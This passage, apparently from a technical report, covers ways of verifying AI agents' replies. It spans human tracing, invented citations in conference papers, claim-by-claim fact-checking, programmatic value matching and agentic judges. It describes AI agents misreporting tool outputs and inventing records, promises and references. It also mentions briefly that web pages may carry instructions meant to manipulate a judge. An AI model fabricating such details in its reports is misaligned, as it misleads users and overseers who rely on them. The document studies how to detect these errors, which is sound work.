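Hwang and colleagues also found that a judge's opinion can influence an expert. When experts disagreed with the judge about whether a passage was relevant, the researchers showed them the judge's reasoning. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative, and they switched more often on topics they knew less well. Judging relevance involves more opinion than checking a file offset, but the result is still a good reason to hide the judge's verdict until the human reader has finished.

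### Invented references that passed peer review

Expert peer reviewers can miss invented citations. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports at least 100 invented citations, which people at the company confirmed by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) counts 53 affected papers, each reviewed by three to five experts.

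Some of the fake references should have been obvious. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another had "Firstname Lastname" in place of a name. Reviewers who read these entries would surely have noticed, so most likely nobody read them. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 23 of the 30 who answered as reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

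Instructions did not solve the problem. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the conference's board said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Like the instruction given to the support-desk judge, this one named the error but did not require reviewers to look up each item.

Ansari also describes citations with a working link or valid identifier that leads to a different paper. Ansari classifies this as the main fault in 4 of the 100 citations and a secondary one in 29 more. A reviewer who follows the link and sees a real paper may stop there, but catching the error requires checking the title and authors too.

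*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that the problem extends beyond NeurIPS, with non-existent references in nearly 300 papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,241 biology papers from first public draft to journal publication and estimates that 85.3% of the non-existent references in the drafts remained in the published versions. Software found most of the suspicious references in these studies because it could look up every entry.

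Software also raises many false alarms, which people are good at clearing. Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 citations that their program had flagged and confirmed 739 as invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented. In one of those, the title and venue were real but every author listed was wrong.

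### How fluent writing misleads people

People can also miss errors in text they do read. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so density alone may not explain the decline.

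Many users look for the wrong signs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had experienced hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. That sign would not help them with the firmware reply, because its false statements are as clear and specific as its true ones.

A model judge sometimes does better than ordinary human annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared the two on 522 summaries of customer-service conversations, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. Both gave yes-or-no answers on whether a summary covered the customer's problem, recorded what the support agent had promised and was true to the conversation. The judge, based on GPT-4o, beat the majority verdict of three human passes on almost every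 measure and worked about 15 times faster.

### Errors that a model found and people missed

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find contradictions within long documents. Its benchmark, FIND, contains 375 test documents, mostly financial and economic reports, and financial experts planted one inconsistency in each. In one example, the text gives a town's available cash as $32,813,163, but the table below it lists $38,813,163. The researchers asked each model to list every inconsistency. GPT-5 did best, finding 64% of the planted ones.

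GPT-5 also found errors that nobody had planted. It made 196 suggestions on 50 papers about language technology, and two of the researchers judged that 136 of the suggestions identified real inconsistencies. None of these changed a paper's conclusions, and some of the papers were early drafts. Even so, the papers' authors knew their own work well and had missed more than two errors per paper on average.

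The models did worse on 45 financial reports in which analysts had already found errors, mostly in long tables of figures. The best models found only 7% to 11% of those errors. But when experts reviewed GPT-5's other suggestions on a sample of these reports, about half were real errors. The analysts and the model had largely found different errors in the same documents, which is a strong reason to use both.

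FIND does not show that GPT-5 reads better than a person, because the researchers did not ask people to search for the planted errors. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may recover more of them. People found it difficult even to judge the model's suggestions. Before discussing their answers, the financial experts agreed with a kappa of only 0.31 and the researchers who graded the papers with 0.38, compared with 0.89 for tracing numbers to files. The tasks differ, since a person tracing a number knows where to look, while the graders had to decide whether two passages really conflicted.

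The benchmark also leaves out errors that a reader can find only by consulting another source. A model looking for contradictions could find the wrong offset in the firmware example if it received both the log and the reply, since they contain different values. It could still miss the invented record, CFG-2207, because an invented record might not contradict anything.

### Which kind of reading to use, and its cost

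This evidence favours a reader who traces every value to its source over one who reads for general quality, even if the second reader has more expertise. Peer reviewers had the expertise to recognise a fake reference but rarely looked, while annotators who looked up each item gave consistent answers. Expertise is most useful in addition to tracing, because an expert can notice that a source is itself wrong or that a real article doesn't support the point. A model can provide another reading, since it catches errors that people overlook. None of these studies compared close reading with ordinary reading on the same agent replies, so this conclusion combines results from different tasks.

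The study by Hwang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the cost. Its experts earned $31 an hour on average and took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. The task took 90 minutes when they also had to assess each report in detail, including the citations for five to eight claims. The extra work took about 14 minutes per report, or roughly two minutes per claim if most of it was checking citations.

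The firmware reply makes six claims. Allowing three minutes to read the request and the reply gives this estimate:

| Task | Time | Cost at $31 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and the reply | 3 minutes | $1.55 |
| Trace six claims at two minutes each | 12 minutes | $6.20 |
| Total | 15 minutes | $7.75 |

The total could be much higher if the reader had to look for CFG-2207 outside the log. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check their 2,530 flagged citations. If everyone had worked full time, that would be about an hour per citation, or another $31. That is an upper limit, since the team probably had other work and checked each citation twice.

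Reading 1,000 replies a day at $7.75 each would take 250 hours and cost $7,750. The cardiology system wrote an answer, checked its claims and corrected it for less than two cents. A team with many replies will therefore have to choose which ones a person reads.

One option is to send people only the claims on which two models disagree. In the cardiology study, a second model disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first had accepted, and the clinician found that 3 of the 11 were wrong. The clinician also read 89 of the undisputed claims and found 2 errors. At two minutes per claim and $31 an hour, finding an error would cost about $4 among the disputed claims and $46 among the others, though a clinician would charge more.

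A team that read only the disputed claims would catch about a third of the errors that the first model had let through. At the error rate the clinician found, the 289 undisputed claims would contain about six or seven errors, twice as many as the disputed claims contain.

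## Checking a reply claim by claim against evidence

A person can check a reply by tracing each value to its source, and software can do the same. A program splits the reply into claims and looks for evidence on each one, and a language model then compares each claim with the evidence. The model doesn't have to judge the whole reply, so good writing and a tidy procedure are less likely to mislead it. Grading a research report one passage at a time, as in the REFLECT tests, is only a partial version of this method because a passage can still contain several claims.

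### Turning the reply into claims

*FineVerify* (2026) presents a method for search agents to check their own answers. Under its instructions, each statement to be checked must express exactly one requirement. A checker must be able to understand the statement on its own and judge it true or false from outside evidence.

Many sentences need rewriting to meet the last condition because they depend on context. For example, "It starts at offset 0x1F40" identifies neither the field nor the file. *TriQua* (2026) includes a test for this problem. A model reads the claim alone and marks words that refer to something outside it, such as "it" or "this", then looks in the original text for what those words mean.

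The program also has to leave out anything evidence can't confirm or refute, such as a hypothetical example or an offer of further help. Otherwise, as *DecMetrics* (2025) warns, the score may unfairly penalise the model for content nobody could verify.

The firmware reply yields the same six claims as before, now reworded so that each can stand alone. All six need checking, and the trajectory gives the same verdicts:

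| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The supplied firmware file stores the serial number in its configuration block | Supported |
| In the supplied firmware file, the serial-number field starts at offset 0x1F40 | Contradicted |
| The serial-number field is 12 characters long | Supported |
| The serial-number field contains plain ASCII text | Supported |
| Section 4.2 of the supplied manual describes the serial-number field | Supported |
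| A record numbered CFG-2207 defines the layout of the serial-number field | Unsupported |

In practice, the program may leave a compound sentence whole, and the judge may then accept it because part of it is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring pattern in its error analysis. A judge could make the same mistake with the first sentence of the firmware reply, since the manual confirms three of its four details.

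*The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that splitting a reply too finely can remove context. For example, an airline agent might write "the second flight departs at 5:00 PM", and the program might shorten this to "the flight departs at 5:00 PM". The shortened claim matches any flight in the tool output that leaves at 5:00 PM, even if the second flight leaves at another time.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this damage by splitting only complex sentences. A model maps how each sentence links people, things and dates. If the links form one compact group, a judge checks the whole sentence at once. If they form a long chain or several separate groups, the judge checks each link with the full sentence as context, then searches again for any part that the evidence did not settle. The researchers report the best average score among the systems they compared, across five underlying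 models.

The first sentence of the firmware reply would probably count as simple, because every detail in it attaches directly to the serial number. The judge would then have to spot two swapped digits while checking the whole sentence at once, so a reply full of identifiers may need to be split into smaller pieces than ordinary prose.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting claims as mixed. None of the work it covers offers a criterion guaranteeing that the pieces preserve the truth of the original claim. It also notes that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead. For example, the agent that looked for a postmortem only in the ticket tracker could accurately report that it found none there, and the user would probably still conclude that nobody wrote one.

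### Combining the verdicts

The usual score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports:

precision = S/(S + C + U)

S, C and U are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims. The firmware reply scores 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 67%.

This formula gives every claim the same weight. The user asked where the file stores the serial number, so they will act on the offset, and most of the other claims are background. A reply whose only error is an invented record would score 5/6, or 83%, the same as a reply whose only error is the offset, yet only the wrong offset could lead a technician to overwrite other data. Padding the reply with 14 true statements about the manual would also raise precision to 18/20, or 90%, with both errors still in place.

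ElementCheck applies a stricter rule. When it examines a sentence in parts, it counts the whole sentence as refuted if any part is refuted, and as supported only if every part is supported. Neither sentence of the firmware reply would pass under that rule.

Failing a reply over a single rejected claim increases false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a reply with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of failing. A team could apply this strict rule only to the claims that answer the user's question, but a person or another model would then have to identify those claims correctly.

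### What each source of evidence can establish

The meaning of "supported" depends on where the evidence came from:

| Source of evidence | What a match shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own tool outputs | The assistant reported what its tools returned | Whether the tools read the right source and returned correct data |
| A document that the user supplied | The reply agrees with the document | Whether the document is correct and up to date |
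| The open web | Published sources agree with the reply | Whether those sources are right, and anything that nobody has published |

Checking an agent's reply naturally starts with its tool outputs. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' runs against formal rules, includes a rule that every entity in the final answer must appear in an earlier tool output. That rule would catch CFG-2207, and a program can enforce it for many values by exact matching.

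Finding a claim's value in the outputs doesn't verify the claim, because the value may describe something else. *The Warrant Gap* separates evidence about the wrong entity from evidence about the right entity but the wrong property, quantity or time. A third category is evidence that seems to support the claim but doesn't when read in context, for example because a condition is missing.

The checker must also exclude the assistant's earlier replies from the evidence. Otherwise, a value invented in one reply can serve as evidence for the next. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research reports, guards against this by instructing its citation checker that the report under review is not external evidence. The problem is harder to detect on the web, where a page may have copied a claim from an AI reply without attribution.

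A checker can confirm what a supplied document states, but how to interpret it is often unclear. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) checked claims about customer-service conversations against the transcripts, such as the claim that a customer chose a dental plan because it covered a specific dentist. Two annotators working without guidelines reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.28.

The researchers then told the annotators to break each claim into parts and verify words with concrete meanings first, then descriptions and interpretations, and finally the relation between them. Agreement rose to 0.58, and reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way, most of which concerned feelings or causes. Claims about the length of a serial number leave much less room for interpretation, so annotators should agree on them more easily.

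A web search can reveal an error in the user's document that checking against the document alone would miss, but it can't verify the offset in a private firmware file. *CompareDR* handles these differences by recording two verdicts for each claim, one on whether the cited source supports it and one on whether all the available evidence does. Under its instructions, failure to retrieve a source does not count as a contradiction. A checker without that rule might call CFG-2207 false because a web search found nothing, even if the record existed in a company's internal database.

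Public claims can be hard to settle too. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judged whether claims were true, and their agreement on the test set was only 0.39 by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. One claim was that "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence covered most states.

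The researchers also had fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. For example, one claim said "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, although some remained. Counting a judge's disagreements with experts is therefore an unreliable way to measure its false alarms.

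### When the evidence is there and the verdict is wrong

A checker can find the right evidence and still misjudge a claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system that searched a prepared store of evidence and then judged each claim. The system got 78 of 293 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had complete evidence. Its most common mistake in those 56 cases was to answer "not enough information" when the evidence settled the claim. In a review of agent replies, that mistake would hold back correct statements.

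The opposite mistake was more common when the store held evidence for a related claim. The system got 15 of 26 such cases wrong, compared with one of 39 where the store held nothing on the subject. A judge could make the same mistake in the firmware example. The manual discusses the serial number's layout at length, and a judge could take that discussion as support for the claim that CFG-2207, the invented record, defines that layout.

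Rules that forced the judge to abstain more often did not solve the problem. They changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of those verdicts had been right, five changes corrected an error, and the other nine replaced one wrong verdict with another. The rule for conflicting evidence worked best. It changed five verdicts, all of which had been wrong, and corrected three.

### From FActScore to current systems

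*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits FActScore, published in 2023, with establishing this kind of evaluation. FActScore splits a text into atomic facts and reports the share that a reliable knowledge source supports. SAFE, published in 2024, uses web search to find the evidence. For each claim, a model rewrites the claim to be self-contained, decides whether it is relevant, writes up to five search queries and judges whether the search results support the claim. This can take eight model calls and five Google searches per claim, so checking the six firmware claims could take 78 calls in total.

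Much of this work is repetitive because claims about the same person or event lead to the same pages, so EAVer groups related claims. If the model's confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence about the group, briefly summarizes the results and reuses that summary for later claims. Zheng and colleagues trained small models to do this with 1,447 demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.8.

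EAVer was compared with older systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of AI replies in which people had labelled 6,954 usable claims. Most claims in such tests are true, so a system could score well on plain accuracy by accepting every claim. The main measure was Macro-F1, which averages one score for supported claims and one for unsupported claims.

| System | Searches per reply | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
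|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| EAVer, on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and a second one. EAVer has the best scores here, but it still passes more than a third of the unsupported claims. The table doesn't show the best that current technology can do, because the researchers tested Opus 4.8 only without search and ran most of the older systems on GPT-4.1.

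The scores cover only claims that a program could match to claims the human annotators had listed. A false statement that the system never extracted does not lower its Macro-F1. EAVer scored 74% for extracting claims, while FActScore scored 31%. Zheng and colleagues think the older systems scored low because they split replies into too many small or redundant claims.

Skipping a search is also risky, because EAVer can be wrong even when it is highly confident. On the second benchmark, its verdicts were correct for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Unfamiliar names lead to precise searches, whereas searches on familiar subjects return many similar pages. For instance, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

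For the firmware reply, a team could skip the model's estimate of its own confidence and look up the offset in the log. That estimate has no good basis when the offset is private, and the lookup takes little effort.

### Checking research reports, and what it costs

Search results show only short extracts of each page, which are often too little to check a technical claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that first reads the whole report to understand each claim in context. It then searches for documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If there still isn't enough evidence and the budget allows, it searches again.

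The verifier's verdicts on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports were correct 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, compared with 55.9% for SAFE. About six in ten of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE, which rejected 59% of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted for checking, accepted 99% of the supported sentences, but its published rates imply that it also accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones.

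Huang and colleagues found that expert labels alone were unreliable. Among the claims that specialists with PhD-level knowledge were checking, they hid 143 with known answers, including 120 with planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After they reviewed the verdicts and arguments of three successively stronger AI verifiers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first review, a wrong AI verdict led them to abandon a correct answer on only 2.8% of the hidden claims.

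Two of those three verifiers were versions of the system under test, so the system influenced the labels later used to grade it. This probably inflates its score, but its accuracy was similar on two outside sets of claims, at 84.6% and 82.0%.

The verifier costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking six claims would cost $6.96, a little less than the earlier estimate of $7.75 for a person to read and trace the firmware reply. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. Most of the money goes to reading outside documents, so checking a reply should cost far less when the evidence is already in the log.

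Cost also affects which claims are worth checking on the web. Huang and colleagues argue that checking a claim only against its cited source is inadequate for research, because the source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. But when a reply only has to report a database entry, an extensive literature search would add expense with little benefit.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

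A verifier that decides for itself what to look up is one kind of agentic judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic judge as one with at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies a particular point or reassesses a judgment using another check's findings, and whose result contributes to the verdict. Running the same judge three times and taking a majority vote, as in the support-desk experiment, would not meet this definition.

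Such a judge can obtain two kinds of evidence that a fixed transcript may lack. The first is the current state of a system. If an agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, the judge can query the database for the refund. The second is outside knowledge, such as current prescribing information for a drug.

In a sample of 34 judges with tools, running code and searching were the most common methods. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge that uses both. It is instructed to start with a web search, add academic databases for claims about research, and prefer running code for claims about calculations. After at most eight rounds, it must return a verdict with its confidence and reasoning.

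The survey found "no uniform agentic advantage" when it compared five agentic judges with three models that reason before judging but don't gather evidence. On each benchmark, the judge had to pick the better of two responses:

| Judge | Agentic? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
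| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RRM | No | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge, which runs code, did best on the first two benchmarks. The other four judges scored below all three ordinary models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The judges use different underlying models, so the table can't isolate the effect of gathering evidence.

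The benchmarks also test that ability poorly, as the survey acknowledges. The benchmarks' response pairs cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, and a strong model can often choose between two answers by reasoning alone. Checking DeepFact's claims required evidence from outside the report, and the specialised verifier did far better than SAFE on them. The benefit of an agentic judge therefore seems to depend on whether the verdict requires information missing from the material it receives. For the firmware reply, nothing is missing, so a judge that compares the claims with the log would gain little from a web search.

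Checking a reply claim by claim adds steps at which the judge can fail. It may pick the wrong claim to check, retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's output, the same faults it is supposed to find in the assistant. If it stores a mistaken finding, later checks may rely on it. A judge with web access may also encounter pages containing instructions meant to manipulate it.

### A separate prompt for each family of errors

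Dividing a judge's task by type of error makes it narrower. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *LexAgentHallu* for agents that answer questions about Chinese law. Working with legal practitioners, they sorted errors into 27 types in seven families, each with its own judge prompt. Four families cover legal sources, legal concepts, court procedure, and how rules apply to the facts. The other three cover the agent's reasoning, memory and use of tools.

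The judge receives the whole trajectory and a checklist for the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted each checklist from a verified answer, and legal experts then corrected it. For each error on the checklist, the judge decides whether it is present and identifies which part of the trajectory caused it.

These categories separate mistakes that a single accuracy item would merge. An agent that cites Article 1300 of the Civil Code has invented a source, because the code has only 1,260 articles. An agent that cites Article 1062 for a rule on joint marital debts has named a real article, but that article covers joint marital property. An agent that reads a case date of 2018 as 2008 has misused a tool output. In the firmware reply, CFG-2207 resembles the invented article, and the swapped offset resembles the misread date.

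Three legally qualified experts reviewed samples of the judge's work. The judge matched the human labels on 86.9% of decisions, while the experts agreed with one another on 95.1%. The system as a whole therefore works fairly well, but these figures don't measure how much the separate prompts contribute.

Even the best combination of model and agent framework had at least one error in 89.0% of runs. The questions were unusually hard, because the researchers kept fixed-answer questions only if six models had failed them on every attempt. The measure is also sensitive to false alarms, because one flag is enough to count a run as faulty. If all 27 error types applied and the judge wrongly flagged each one 5% of the time, independently, a flawless run would have a 75% chance of at least one flag.

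On questions with fixed answers, the judge found a legal error in an average of 68% of the runs that reached the correct answer, and a fault in the agent's process in 37%. False alarms may inflate these rates too, but the rates still suggest that comparing only the final answer with an answer key leaves many supporting statements unchecked.

### How OpenAI grades factuality

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests that use models with web access to measure how often the company's assistants make factual errors. In one, the grader looks for major and minor errors in replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The other uses public prompts, including FActScore's requests for biographies. The o3 model lists the factual claims relevant to the prompt, and a program divides them into batches of ten. Another instance of o3 then searches the web and marks each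 claim true, false or unsure. It also receives the original prompt and the full reply, which makes it less likely to take a claim out of context.

To validate the first grader, people independently assessed claims it had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This fits the NewsBench review, where many of the judge's apparent false alarms were justified.

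An agreement rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims were false. If only 10% were, a grader that marked everything true would agree with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time. The comparison also covered only the claims the grader had extracted, so it could not reveal errors in the statements it left out.

On the ChatGPT prompts, the share of claims with an error was 65% lower for GPT-5 with reasoning than for o3, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 78% lower. On the public prompts, o3 graded the replies, including its own. Leniency towards its own replies would have made o3 look better, so it can't explain why GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors there.

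A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported results on three harder sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets. Because OpenAI chose prompts on which errors were likely, the results don't represent everyday use.

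OpenAI measures both the share of claims with errors and the share of replies with at least one error, and the two can improve at very different rates. If the error rate per claim falls by 60%, from 10% to 4%, and errors are independent, the share of 20-claim replies with at least one error falls only from 88% to 56%. A user who needs every number in a reply to be right would notice much less improvement than the 60% drop suggests.

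OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) returns to the conversations that users had flagged. It measures whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. According to OpenAI, Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones.

The second measure avoids the problem with averages because it follows one error that mattered enough for someone to report. But it misses errors that users didn't notice. A technician who trusted the offset 0x1F40, for example, would have had no reason to flag the reply.

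## Matching identifiers and numbers against records by program

If a reply gives an offset as 0x1F40 and the record has 0x1F04, a program can flag the mismatch without anyone having to suspect it. The two values may look almost the same to a person or a language model, but a program compares them character by character. It can check a long part number just as easily, and it flags a wrong value even if the value looks plausible.

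Identifiers suit this kind of check because they can't be paraphrased. A reply can correctly describe where to find a serial number in many ways, but the record has only one number, so a program only has to check whether the number in the reply occurs in the log.

### The matching procedure

The program looks for the provenance of each value in the reply:

```
log = the user's message + all tool outputs
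for each typed value v in the reply:
    v = normalise(v)
    source = places in log with an equal value of the same type
    if source is empty:
        source = an allowed calculation on logged values that gives v
    if v's type has an outside registry:
        look v up there and note the result
    else if source is empty and a read-only command can test v:
        run the command and note the result
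    report v, its source and any result
    if source is empty:
        report "no provenance" and the closest value in log
```

A typed value is a value that the program recognises as an offset, record ID, price, date, file path, package name or reference. The type matters because a manual might give 8000 as a buffer size, which would not be evidence for an offset of 8000. Normalising means converting different spellings of a value to one form, so that "3 May 2026" matches "2026-05-03". The log excludes the assistant's own messages, as in claim-by-claim checking.

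The program should repeat only commands that read data. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice.

On the firmware reply, the procedure gives these results:

| Value in the reply | Match in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offset 0x1F40 | None; the closest offset is 0x1F04, from the file search | No provenance |
| Length of 12 characters | The manual gives 12 | Found |
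| Section 4.2 | The assistant opened this section | Found |
| Record CFG-2207 | None | No provenance |

The program flags only the two errors. It can also read the 12 bytes at 0x1F40, which would show that they are not the serial number. If the company keeps a database of its records, the program can look up CFG-2207 there. A person or a model still has to check two of the reply's six claims, that the field is in the configuration block and that it is plain text, because they contain no typed value.

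A match is stronger evidence when the value is unlikely to appear in the record by chance. A four-digit hexadecimal offset has 65,536 possible values, so a random wrong one has less than a 1% chance of matching any of the 500 offsets in a log. The number 12 probably occurs many times in any manual, so finding it shows very little unless the program also checks that it refers to a length.

### False alarms and misses

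A plain text search would make four kinds of mistake that the procedure has to deal with:

| Case | Mistake of a plain search | Remedy | Where a model's judgment is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives 0x1F04 as 7940 | False alarm | Convert both to whole numbers | Nowhere |
| The reply adds up listed prices | False alarm | Redo the sum | Deciding which items belong in it |
| The reply rounds $19.97 to $20 | False alarm | Round the logged value in the same way | Deciding whether rounding is acceptable |
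| The reply attaches a real ID to the wrong thing | Miss | Compare what each value describes | Working out what the sentence refers to |

Each remedy can let errors through if it is too loose. The wrong offset, 8,000 in decimal, is within 1% of the correct 7,940, and 7,940 rounded to the nearest thousand is also 8,000. A program that allowed either approximation for every number would therefore accept the wrong offset. Offsets have to match exactly, although rounding may be fine for a price or a temperature.

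A program that accepts any combination of prices as a match for a total will also pass some wrong totals by chance. Ten prices can be combined in 1,013 ways that use at least two of them. If each price is under $20, those combinations could match up to 5% of all amounts below $200. It is safer for a model to identify the items in the total and for the program to add them up.

The hardest error to catch is a real value in the wrong place. If one order cost $40 and another $60, a reply that swaps the prices contains only values from the log, so looking up each value won't reveal the swap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found this kind of error in papers written by research agents. Where a tool returns labelled fields, a program can store each price with its order number. A model then only has to convert the reply's sentence into the same form, and the program can compare the two.

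Some false statements contain no value for the program to look up. Of the four invented promises in Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, only the €10 voucher contains a typed value. A matcher would miss the cancelled subscription, the replacement and the courier, as did the experiment's rule-based program, which ignored the reply's wording.

### Two tests of value matching

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a validator that includes such a matcher and used it to re-score 33,583 runs by 13 agents. The agents worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, so for most tasks a program could work out what the correct tool call should have returned. The validator uses text patterns to extract typed values from the answer. It accepts a value that appears in the correct tool output or the user's question, or that results from a simple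 calculation, such as an average, or a unit conversion.

Normalisation made a modest difference. The validator marked 46.8% of the baseline runs as correct. This fell to 44.1% when Gurram stopped it from converting times to one format, and to 45.0% when it no longer accepted calculated values.

Three people also labelled a sample of runs, and the validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of 85. Gurram compared these 18 cases with the correct tool outputs and found that the validator was right in 16, the people were right in none, and two were ambiguous. The people were at a disadvantage because they had only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not the correct temperature.

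Another of Gurram's experiments shows why the matcher must know which tool output is correct. A program changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, so the agent received real data about the wrong city. When the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong runs rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. A matcher that searched all the tool outputs would find Manchester's temperature in the log and pass the answer. Gurram's validator avoids this by comparing the answer with the output for London, but that output may not exist outside a simulation.

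A much cruder matcher did badly. It withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output, including 62 answers from GPT-4o-mini. Only 24% of those 62 counted as wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because the program also checked list numbering and pieces of dates. The 24% is rough because the test that decided which answers were wrong agreed with human labels no better than chance.

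*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) avoids some text searching by saving the facts when the tool runs. The software that runs the tool writes a receipt with the number of results and important values such as senders and prices. It signs the receipt with a key the model can't access, so the model can't forge one. The model tags each claim in its reply with the receipt that claim relies on, and a program checks the claim against the receipt.

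Basu planted 1,200 errors in simulated replies and added 600 clean replies. The receipt system detected 91% of the errors and flagged 4% of the clean replies, while a set of text patterns detected 35% and flagged 8%. The two detection rates may be too high, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their published rates average only 87% and 25%. The system did slightly worse in Chinese, where large numbers are grouped by ten thousands and the program sometimes misread them.

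### Checking where the agent looked

Receipts can show that a reply reported no results when the search returned three, but not that the agent searched in the wrong place. Flynt designed GroundEval, published in June 2026, to check for the second error without a judge.

GroundEval first records a run and drafts a contract from it. The contract lists the places the agent must check, the evidence it may use and the expected answer, and a person corrects it before use. A program then compares other runs with the contract. The questions fall into three groups:

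- **Silence:** whether the agent searched everywhere it should have before saying that something did not happen.
- **Perspective:** whether a given person could have known something on a given date, with the files that person was allowed to see.
- **Counterfactual:** whether one event caused another, according to the links in the event log.

Each run gets an answer score and a trajectory score between 0 and 1, which the program combines:

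S = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

The weights wₐ and wₜ are 0.3 and 0.7 for Silence, 0.4 and 0.6 for Perspective, and 0.5 each for Counterfactual. The violation rate v is the share of tool calls that broke a limit on access or dates. A rate of 50% cuts the run's score to a quarter of its value.

Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 logged events. One question was whether anyone had created a certain wiki page on 2 March 2026. The agent answered no, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. The answer score was 0 and the trajectory score 0.273, for a total of 0.191. Two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same reply 0.90 and 0.85. They saw only the question and the reply, so they might have caught the error if given the log.

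The overall results are harder to interpret:

| Questions | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|
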